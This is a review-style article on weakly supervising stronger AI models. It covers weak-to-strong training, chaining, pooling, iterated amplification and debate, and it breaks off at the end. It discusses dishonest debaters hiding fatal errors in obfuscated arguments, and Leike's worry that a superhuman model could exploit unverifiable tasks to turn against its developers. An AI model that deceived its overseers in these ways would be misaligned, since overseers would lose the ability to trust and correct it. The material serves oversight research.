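# Chaining, pooling and debate: improving weak supervision of stronger AI models

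## Weak supervisors, strong students and three ways to improve supervision

Weak supervision of stronger AI models means training or judging a capable model with feedback from a less capable person or model. AI developers study it because they expect to need it. Today they steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the kinds they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A person could not reliably check whether such code follows the instructions or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses nearly the same example and adds that models already generate vast amounts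 of code.

Researchers have proposed three ways to improve weak supervision. A chain passes the weak supervisor's supervision up through models of intermediate size, a pool combines several weak supervisors, and debate shows the supervisor arguments between strong models before it judges. Whether any of these stops the final model from learning the supervisor's mistakes depends on how students learn mistakes, and most of the evidence on that comes from a single experimental setup.

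### The weak-to-strong experiment

A direct test of people supervising a superhuman model can't be scored if nobody can check the model's work. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided this problem by substituting a small language model for the person and a large one for the superhuman model, on tasks with known answers. The experiment has three steps.

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels (fine-tuning is further training on a particular task). This model is the weak supervisor, and its test score is the weak score.
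2. The weak supervisor labels a second set of examples, which it has not trained on. The researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on these weak labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the supervision is perfect.

If the student scores higher than its supervisor, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred. Burns and colleagues measure its size as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

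PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

PGR measures improvement from the supervisor's score rather than from the student's score before training, which can make weak labels look more useful than they are. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a 13-billion-parameter student answered 73.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly with no extra training. It reached 74.7% after training on labels from a teacher that scored 43.1%, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. PGR for that case is about 0.83. The paper instead reports "recovery", which measures improvement from the untrained student's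 score and is only 12% here. The two measures are not interchangeable, and PGR can be high even when the weak labels barely improved the student.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. They ran the setup with no special training method on three kinds of task, and the results differed a great deal.

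On 22 language datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions, even very weak supervisors let large students recover more than 20% of the gap. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move, PGR instead fell as the student grew for a given supervisor. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. Some students with very weak supervisors scored below the same model with no fine-tuning.

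The third task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. It is the task closest to RLHF, where developers use such predictions to train the chatbot. It also gave the poorest results. Students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

These results come from models that are now several generations old, but the basic difficulty remains. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026, repeated the setup with newer open models on chat preferences, mathematics and code. Most established methods reached a PGR of around 0.2. On chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four of those methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. The agents could submit answers for scoring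 as often as they liked, so their score on that dataset is partly due to selection. Their best method still carried over to new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, the gain was within the noise. The low figures of 2023 can therefore be improved, but nobody has shown a method that improves them everywhere.

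### Why students inherit mistakes

Training on weak labels pushes the student to reproduce those labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student able to fit anything would copy its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. The student can therefore outperform its supervisor only if something stops it from copying the supervisor's errors.

One possible explanation is the student's existing knowledge. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, and that the weak labels mostly indicate which task to perform. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the experiment on 12 pairs of open models and describes the effect in terms of complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, because each has knowledge the other lacks.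 Limited data can also make it harder for the student to copy the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this for linear regression, where a finite number of weakly labelled examples confines the student to a small part of the space of possible solutions, so it cannot match the teacher exactly.

When these brakes fail, the student overfits to the weak labels. Overfitting usually means that a model memorises examples it has seen many times. Here it can happen in a single pass through the data, because the student learns the supervisor's habits rather than particular examples. Burns and colleagues saw this where the gap between supervisor and student was large. Accuracy against the correct answers rose at first, then dropped well before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by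 about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. This isn't usable in practice, because finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real weak supervisor lacks.

A small simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows how this depends on the amount of data. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student fitted its training set perfectly but was about as accurate as its supervisor on new cases. With 2,000, it overtook the supervisor. With 20,000, it generalized well early on, then got worse as training continued.

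How often the student agrees with its supervisor is a more direct sign of copying. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student gives the same answer on 75%, the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 15% of them. In the 2023 experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students were copying some errors. Larger students copied fewer, which surprised the researchers. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's label, reduced the copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

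Whether a student learns its supervisor's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of yes-or-no questions at random, nothing in a question predicts the errors, and the rule that best fits the labels is still the correct one. A student with enough data will learn that rule and treat the wrong labels as noise. But if the supervisor is wrong on every question that contains a double negative, the student can learn the mistake as easily as it learns the task.

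Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on a set of science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could imitate it exactly, the student barely improved on it. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. They also randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student then scored close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, because it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

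Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for a student that fits a linear model to fixed features by least squares. Write *e* for the supervisor's error and split it into a part that the student can represent, *Pe*, and a remainder that it cannot, *Qe*. The student's expected squared error is then

*A* + ‖*Pe*‖²

where *A* is the error that the student would make even on correct labels. The remainder disappears, and the student beats its supervisor whenever ‖*Qe*‖² is larger than *A*. In one of their examples the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, while the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Large language models are not linear learners, so the formula does not carry over to them directly. It agrees with the classifier experiments, though, that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine what its student inherits.

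### Two weaknesses of the analogy

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which a small model supervising a large one differs from a person supervising a superhuman model. Both differences could make their results too optimistic.

They call one of them pretraining leakage. Large language models learn from human text, which already contains human-level work on most of the tasks in these experiments, so the weak labels may only need to bring out something the student has already seen. A superhuman model's most important abilities may not appear in its training text, and could be harder to bring out. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of two open model families and found that students began to surpass their supervisors only after enough pretraining. In their mathematical model,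 the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. Some evidence suggests that leakage doesn't fully explain the students' gains. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervise newer vision models that had never seen a class label in pretraining, and the students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap.

The other weakness is that future models may imitate people more easily than today's models imitate small ones. A model trained on human text gets good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but has little reason to learn the quirks of a small language model. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by writing the weak supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made copying effortless. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the extra confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046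 with it. A forum post that shares the paper's title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), argues that copying should return anyway once the student is strong enough relative to its teacher. Nobody knows how large that gap is, and it can't be estimated from the inverse trend of 2023, in which larger students copied less.

### Chain, pool and debate

A chain, which Burns and colleagues call bootstrapping, replaces one large step with several small ones. Only the smallest model trains on correct labels. It then labels a fresh batch of examples, the next model up trains on that batch and labels another, and so on to the largest. Chaining can help because students in some settings learn better from a supervisor close to their own size. This was true of the chess puzzles, where a chain improved on direct supervision. But each model may pass on whatever systematic errors it has learned. Iterated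 amplification is similar, except that it gives the current model extra help at every step before the next model learns to imitate it.

A pool keeps the single step but uses several weak supervisors, which might be models of different sizes, hand-written rules or human experts. Each labels the same examples, and a vote or weighted average combines their answers into one label per example for the student. Another option is to discard every example on which they disagree, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues include a two-teacher version of this in their comparisons. Pooling can cancel mistakes that the supervisors make independently, but it cannot remove an error they all make on the same example, and their agreement may make that error look more reliable. Li and Cai point out that a student can beat the pooled labels it learned from without beating the best single supervisor or coming near a student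 trained on correct labels.

Debate changes what the supervisor sees before it answers. Two strong models, often copies of the same one, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides. The verdict is then used as a training signal, either as a reward for the winning debater or as a label for a student. Debate doesn't make the judge more capable, but researchers hope the judge will decide better because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one strong model argue for one answer, which may be wrong, to check that the opposition itself matters and not just hearing from a knowledgeable model.

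All three schemes could let errors compound. Here, compounding means that the final student repeats more of its supervisors' errors, or adds more errors to them, than the same student would if the same weak model supervised it directly. Test scores alone can miss this. For example, a weak supervisor might get 40 of 100 questions wrong. A student that learns from it directly might get 30 wrong, 20 of them the supervisor's mistakes and 10 its own. A student at the end of a chain might get only 25 wrong, but all 25 could be the first supervisor's mistakes. The chain would then score better but pass on more of the original errors. Separating the two effects requires comparing the models' answers question by question.

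## The arguments for iterated amplification, bootstrapping and debate

Chaining and debate come from proposals that researchers made when language models were too weak to test them properly. Researchers argued for them with thought experiments, complexity theory and toy demonstrations. Such arguments can show how a scheme would work if its assumptions held and can reveal ways it could fail, but they can't show that real people and models meet those assumptions. Iterated amplification is the most useful of these proposals for understanding the rest, because it separates improving the supervision (amplification) from training a model on it (distillation).

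### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that are too hard for a person to do or even judge. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's snap judgement may be poor, and the real results would take ten years to arrive. But the person can break the question up and ask which design costs less, which serves passengers better and what could go wrong with each. If copies of an AI model answer those questions, the person can weigh the answers and reach a better verdict than one copy could alone. The model then trains on that verdict.

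The full loop has four steps.

1. A human overseer receives a question and asks a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers it. The overseer asks a fixed number of further subquestions, which can depend on the earlier answers, and then writes a final answer.
3. The model trains to predict the final answer directly from the original question.
4. The overseer uses the improved model as the new helper, and the cycle repeats.

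The first two steps are amplification and the third is distillation. At the start the model answers at random, so the overseer can answer only what a person could answer unaided. Once the model has learned those simple answers, the overseer can give it simple pieces of harder questions, and the model then learns the harder answers. The model's help doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their joint answer is still worth learning from.

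Beth Barnes, a researcher who has worked on debate, described the process on the podcast AXRP (2021) as imitating deeper and deeper trees. The first model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who can pass tasks to that model, and eventually a single model imitates a whole hierarchy of people.

The 2018 experiments used a short program instead of a human overseer. In one task, the model is given 64 numbered items, each of which points to another, and must say where a path leads after up to 63 steps. The program can look up a single step. To answer a 40-step question, it uses the model to find where the first 20 steps lead, then where another 20 lead from there. A model that has learned paths of two or three steps can therefore help produce answers for paths of four to seven. Learning those prepares it for paths of eight to fifteen, and so on.

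Christiano and colleagues tested five tasks of this sort. The table simplifies the way the program splits some of them.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a path lead after many steps? | Go half the distance, then half again | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Evaluate the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
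| Union find | What label does this node's group carry? | Find a node on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that node | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two nodes? | Find the first node on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

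For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed only thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

The experiments also show errors accumulating on a small scale. The model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate on questions at each level than the model was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers at once. Two features of the setup limited these errors. The researchers made the problems larger only after the model had reached 85% accuracy at predicting its training answers, and on the shortest-path task, the program checked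 the model's suggestions against the graph and rejected impossible ones.

These results show that a model can learn stably from a target that keeps changing, even when nobody supplies the final answers. But the overseer was a program that split every question correctly and could always look up basic facts without error. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

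### Why a small error rate matters

An overseer with more help can solve harder problems and still fail more often, so Christiano separates two requirements. Capability amplification has to make the combined system more capable than its parts, and reliability amplification has to make it fail less often than they do. By failure he means acting against the overseer's interest, which is worse than an ordinary mistake. He imagines that each copy nearly always acts in its overseer's interest but has a small chance of failing in this way.

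Suppose ten copies of a model contribute to every answer, each copy fails 1% of the time independently of the others, and one bad contribution spoils the answer. Almost 10% of answers will then be bad. A new model that faithfully imitates those answers will also fail almost 10% of the time, so ten copies of it will spoil about 63% of answers. After a third round, nearly every answer will be bad.

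Christiano proposes redundancy as a remedy. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote. If two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two copies fail, which reduces a 1% failure rate to about 0.03%. A system that combines ten such group decisions then gives a bad answer only 0.3% of the time, so it is both more capable and more reliable than a single copy. With these numbers, the scheme works only if the starting failure rate is below about 3%, because above that level combining ten decisions adds failures faster than voting removes them.

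The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies of one model may well fail on the same questions. If each copy fails on a certain question 60% of the time, taking a majority vote of three copies raises the failure rate on that question to about 65%, even if they fail independently. Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification.

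For voting to work, the copies need to recognise each other's good answers. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies choose at random and can't tell which is which, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, because a much cleverer bad one could steer the discussion. Time they spend arguing is time they can't spend on the task, so making them more reliable also makes them somewhat less capable. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that combining the two kinds of amplification could produce a net gain in both reliability and capability.

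### Bootstrapping

Iterated amplification is one version of bootstrapping, a more general idea in which each agent oversees a slightly smarter one. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, the first overseer is a weak agent that thinks for a long time, and the process continues until it reaches the limits of technology. Burns and colleagues describe a version that developers of superhuman AI might use. The developers would align a model that is only slightly superhuman, use it to align a smarter one, and so on.

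A person who has to answer immediately may miss a slightly smarter system's mistakes, but may be able to catch them with a day to think or several copies of the previous system to consult. Making each system only slightly smarter than the last keeps the gap in ability small enough for this extra effort to close.

Critics doubt that an agent stays aligned as bootstrapping makes it more capable. *ALBA*, a response to one of Christiano's bootstrapping proposals, argues that it makes no sense to call an agent aligned without reference to its abilities. For example, an agent with ordinary abilities can safely pursue a measure of human happiness that works perfectly in ordinary circumstances, but a much more capable agent might bring about circumstances that nobody considered, where the measure no longer tracks happiness. "The same alignment with more ability" may therefore not describe anything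 definite.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues more broadly that no single version of the scheme appears to satisfy all the requirements together. It says Christiano had answers to individual objections, but each answer seemed to make some other difficulty worse. This complaint is about missing details and doesn't prove that bootstrapping fails. The toy experiments don't answer it, because their program never had to make a value judgement or deal with an unfamiliar situation.

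### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters state their answers before arguing, and a human judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither ever has to lie. After training, users can take a model's opening answer without running the debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate refutation with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have time to consider every argument about every destination, but each debater has a reason to raise the argument that matters most.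 If both argue well, the single line of argument they pursue is evidence about all the lines they left out.

Their formal support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. Replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If *H* answers a question *q* alone, it can solve problems in the class P. If a model proposes some evidence *x* and *H* only has to check it, *H* can solve problems in NP. Now add an opponent who replies with *y*. The pair of models can settle questions of the form

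there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts

and each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers the whole of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. More exactly, for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which perfect play by both debaters gives the right answer.

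Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how a judge can settle a question they could not answer alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 180 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, say 97 and 83. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 75, so he challenges that figure, and Alice must split it again. After ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take just 100 splits, although no judge could count its primes directly.

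The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and can carry out any computation, and that the judge applies the checking rule without error. Irving and colleagues therefore present it as an analogy and list several ways real debates could fall short. People may cling to a false belief whatever the argument. Some conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of evidence and may not reduce to one step that the judge can check. Training could also go in circles. Two models could learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying successfully. The paper's only experiment used a digit classifier as the judge, so these questions about people and language remained open.

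### Obfuscated arguments

Bob can easily refute a lie in the prime-counting game because he knows which half of the range Alice got wrong. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they tested debate with human judges and debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even after they had repaired several flaws in the rules. They had no fix for this problem and suggest that it may limit both debate and iterated amplification.

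For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a fast test and learns that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any of the number's divisors, and the judge doesn't understand the test. Alice splits her claim into two parts, that there is no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and that there is none in the upper half. Bob knows that at least one of these is false. To say which, he may have to factor the number, and for many numbers of this size no known method can do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't need to know where the divisor is either. Bob can complain that her argument is too obscure to check, but the judge can't accept that complaint on its own, since a dishonest Bob could make it against any long, correct argument.

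Amplification can fail on the same question even when the model is honest. Suppose the overseer splits the range into 1,000 pieces and asks a copy of the model about each. A divisor is very unlikely to be in any particular piece, so each copy reasonably answers that there is none. The overseer combines these answers and concludes that the number is prime, even if it isn't.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed a related weakness in the original argument, which could require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. No real model could do this. The new protocols let the honest debater win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. Irving and colleagues had left that case open, because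 a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looked plausible while the final outcome was absurdly unlikely.

A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach a conclusion in a few steps that make sense to another model, while a version that a person could check would be too long for the model to write out. The natural solution is to split the argument into simpler and simpler parts and have the debate examine only one path through them, but an honest debater may again be unable to say which path leads to a hidden error.

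In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to get around this. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, so it doesn't have to say which part is false. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the 600-digit example, Bob could spread his doubt across the 1,000 pieces by giving each a slightly reduced chance of being free of divisors. Alice can beat him only by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, which would require knowing where the divisor is. An honest debater can therefore win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

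The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the estimates for their parts change a little. Splitting a claim into 1,000 parts that must all be true gives an unstable argument. If the number were prime, an honest Alice would need another way to prove it. The protocol protects the judge from hidden errors, but it may leave some true answers without a winning argument. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

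Relying on debate for safety requires further assumptions too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) discusses a safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one requires debate to provide a trustworthy reward, and it also makes assumptions about whether training converges and whether the models explore enough possible arguments. Elasky and colleagues tested only the reward, and found that weak judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy in three of five model pairings.

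### What each scheme takes from amplification

Irving and colleagues discovered debate while trying to understand amplification, and they argue that the two are nearly equivalent. Computer scientists can define PSPACE through games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. The main difference in practice is that a person, or a model that imitates one, chooses the subquestions in amplification, while an opponent chooses them in debate. The opponent gains by finding the subquestion that exposes a mistake, which helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to find the right one.

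Debate also changes the incentives. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies in amplification answer each subquestion independently, while a debater answers it to defend a position it has already taken.

A chain, a pool and debate each keep a different part of the original loop.

| Scheme | What improves the signal before training | What the student learns from | Where the gain comes from |
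|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | An overseer splits the question and copies of the model answer the parts | The combined answer | Extra work on each question |
| Chain | Nothing | The previous model's labels | Knowledge that the next model already has |
| Pool | Several supervisors answer the same question | Their vote or average | Independent errors that cancel, and differences in what the supervisors know |
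| Debate | Strong models argue and expose each other's errors | The judge's verdict | The strong model's own knowledge |

The argument for amplification is inductive. If an overseer with helpers is better than the current model and just as trustworthy, and the next model imitates that overseer accurately, then the next model is also better and trustworthy. The same reasoning applies to the model after it.

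In iterated amplification, a student that copies its target perfectly improves on the previous model, because amplification makes the target better than that model. A plain chain has no amplification step. Each student trains on the previous model's labels, so perfect copying would leave the largest model exactly as accurate as the smallest. Any gain has to come from what each student learned before this training.

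The chain also stops using its original source of correct answers after the first model. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the program splits up questions and looks up true facts in every round, which gives repeated chances to correct the model. The chain therefore faces Christiano's reliability problem without that correction.

Adding a pool comes close to that remedy. Its members all answer the same question, like the three copies that vote on a decision, whereas capability amplification gives the copies different parts of a problem. A majority vote can make answers more reliable, but it can't produce an answer that no member gave. Supervisors with different knowledge can still be more accurate together than any of them alone, which is a reason to prefer different models over copies of one. Christiano's conditions for voting apply here too. Pools can also work inside the other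 schemes. For example, Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges if single judges turn out to be too biased.

Debate keeps more of the amplification because it gives the judge information the judge lacks. As in a chain, that information comes from the strong model. But a debater has to state its reasons where an opponent can attack them, whereas a student in a chain overrides its supervisor's labels during training without anyone checking its reasons.

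That protection fails when the opponent doesn't know that a claim is false. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both sides, so that neither can get away with lies that the other is too weak to refute. But two copies of one model are likely to share false beliefs, which neither will challenge. The PSPACE theorem assumes perfect debaters, so it doesn't cover errors that real debaters share.

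### Combining better oversight with weak-to-strong training

Debate and amplification are forms of scalable oversight, which helps a supervisor judge work it could not judge alone. Weak-to-strong training accepts the supervisor's errors and tries to make the student learn the right thing anyway. The LessWrong post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* describes these as two orthogonal approaches to the same problem, and Burns and colleagues call them complementary. A student trained on the labels from a debate can improve on them further, and if it is good at overriding mistakes, the debate does not have to be as reliable.

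In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper, lists specific ways to combine the two approaches. People could judge a set of debates, and the developer could then train its strongest model to extend their judgements to new debates. Or a system could split a task into parts that can't be split further, and score those parts with a model trained by weak-to-strong methods. He also suggests using one approach to check the other, for example by training a model with scalable oversight and then evaluating it with a separate reward model that learned from human labels.

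Leike aims to supervise models with up to 10,000 times more effective pretraining compute than human-level ones, or four factors of ten. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one of these factors. Because judging work is easier than producing it, human evaluation might cover at least one or two more, and scalable oversight would have to cover the remaining one or two. He calls the target an educated guess and the numbers mostly illustrative. Adding the contributions also assumes that each method works as well in combination as it does alone, which nobody had tested.

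Leike's main reservation is about relying on generalization alone. Developers who use weak-to-strong training take what he calls a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can evaluate. A superhuman model might also realise that nobody can check its work on those tasks, and choose that moment to turn against its developers. Leike would rather combine weak-to-strong training with other checks, such as asking the same question in different ways, comparing an answer with the answers to its parts, and inspecting the model's internal workings. A model that passed every check would have to be either truthful or an extremely consistent liar, and he hopes that enough checks would make lying that consistently too hard for the model. As with a vote, though, additional checks help only if they don't all miss the same lie.

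## Mathematical models of error in a chain of supervisors

A chain improves on its first supervisor only if its training steps remove more errors than they add. The arguments for bootstrapping suggest that this could happen but don't estimate how many errors would be removed or added. Researchers have since proved theorems about a single step, in which one student learns from one weak supervisor. To calculate the errors, they study systems simpler than language models. The theorems therefore give sufficient conditions for a student to improve but don't show whether real models meet them. For such a theorem to cover a chain, its conditions must also hold at the next step, when the supervisor has itself learned from weak labels.

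### Errors that a student cannot fit

A student may override a wrong label because learning it would force the student to get other examples wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their running example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

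An enthusiastic review might mention a horrible villain, and the rule would wrongly label it negative. The rule would correctly label a paraphrase that calls the film incredible and leaves out "horrible". A student that gives the same answer to a text and its paraphrases can't match both labels. If most of the paraphrases have correct labels, the student fits its training data best by getting the original right too.

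This works only if the student responds to meaning. A student that just counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing else. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so the classifier couldn't easily single out two words.

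The theorem needs a definition of which examples are neighbours, such as paraphrases of each other. It also requires a property called expansion, which means that correctly labelled examples have many mislabelled neighbours. The exact condition applies to any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples that the student could get right. If the set contains a fraction *s* of all correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than a fraction *c* × *s* of the mislabelled ones. With *c* = 0.8, for instance, a set with half of the correctly labelled examples must have more than 40% of the mislabelled ones as neighbours.

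Let *α* be the supervisor's error rate within one class, such as positive reviews, and let *d* be how often the student disagrees with the weak labels there. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, then

student's error ≤ *d* + *α*(1 − 3*c*/2)

provided that *α* is below one half and *d* is not too large. With a supervisor error of 10%, disagreement of 8% and *c* = 0.8, the student's error is at most 6%. Without expansion, the same figures would guarantee only that it is no higher than 18%, because the student might keep every wrong label and also reject some correct ones. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for students that give most neighbours the same answer, with an extra error term for the examples where the student is inconsistent.

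They tested the theory on reviews from the film site IMDb. The two classes gave opposite results.

| Reviews that the rule labelled | Measured expansion, *c* | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's highest error in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but made slightly more errors than the rule on positive ones, where the bound didn't guarantee an improvement. One training step can therefore correct a supervisor's errors in one part of a task but not in another. On reviews that the rule hadn't labelled, the student's error rate was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

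These measurements of expansion are approximate, since finding the least favourable set of examples takes too much computation. They also require the correct labels to identify the supervisor's mistakes, so a developer with only a weak supervisor couldn't make them.

The argument also doesn't automatically apply at each step of a chain. If a student gives a text and its paraphrases the same answer, it will label them all correctly or all incorrectly. When that student then labels data for a larger model, its mislabelled examples have few correctly labelled neighbours, so expansion is low and the theorem guarantees little. The larger model would have to detect similarities that the smaller one missed. For example, it might recognise that a sarcastic review and a blunt one express the same opinion, when the smaller model could match only close paraphrases.

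### Misfit between student and supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simpler bound for tasks whose answers are numbers. They measure error as the average squared difference from the correct answers. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's, once the student has finished training. Their result is

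student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 9 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 5. The result depends on three assumptions.

- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in the set also belongs to it. This is true when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- The correct function belongs to that set.
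- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's over all possible inputs, not just over a sample.

The proof is geometric. Each function is a point, with the supervisor outside the student's set and the correct function inside it. Training moves the student to the point in the set nearest the supervisor. At that point, the angle between the directions to the supervisor and to the correct function is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short move towards the correct function would stay inside the set and bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have been at the nearest point. Pythagoras' theorem then implies that the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them. Rearranging this gives the bound.

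Disagreement with the supervisor raises the bound on the student's error in Lang and colleagues' analysis but lowers it in Charikar and colleagues'. The latter assumes that the correct function is in the student's set, so whatever the student fails to copy from the supervisor is error. Without that assumption, the student may be failing to copy correct answers. Charikar and colleagues allow for small departures from this ideal case by adding terms to the bound. One depends on how close the student's set comes to the correct function. Others shrink only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes sixteen times as much data.

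Classification needs a different measure of error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train classifiers. In their version, the student averages the outputs of many small classifiers, 100 in some experiments, and minimises the mismatch with the supervisor in the opposite direction from standard training, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds for classification, traces the student's main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective, and warns against training for too long on weak labels.

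If Charikar and colleagues' assumptions held at every step of a chain, the bounds would add up:

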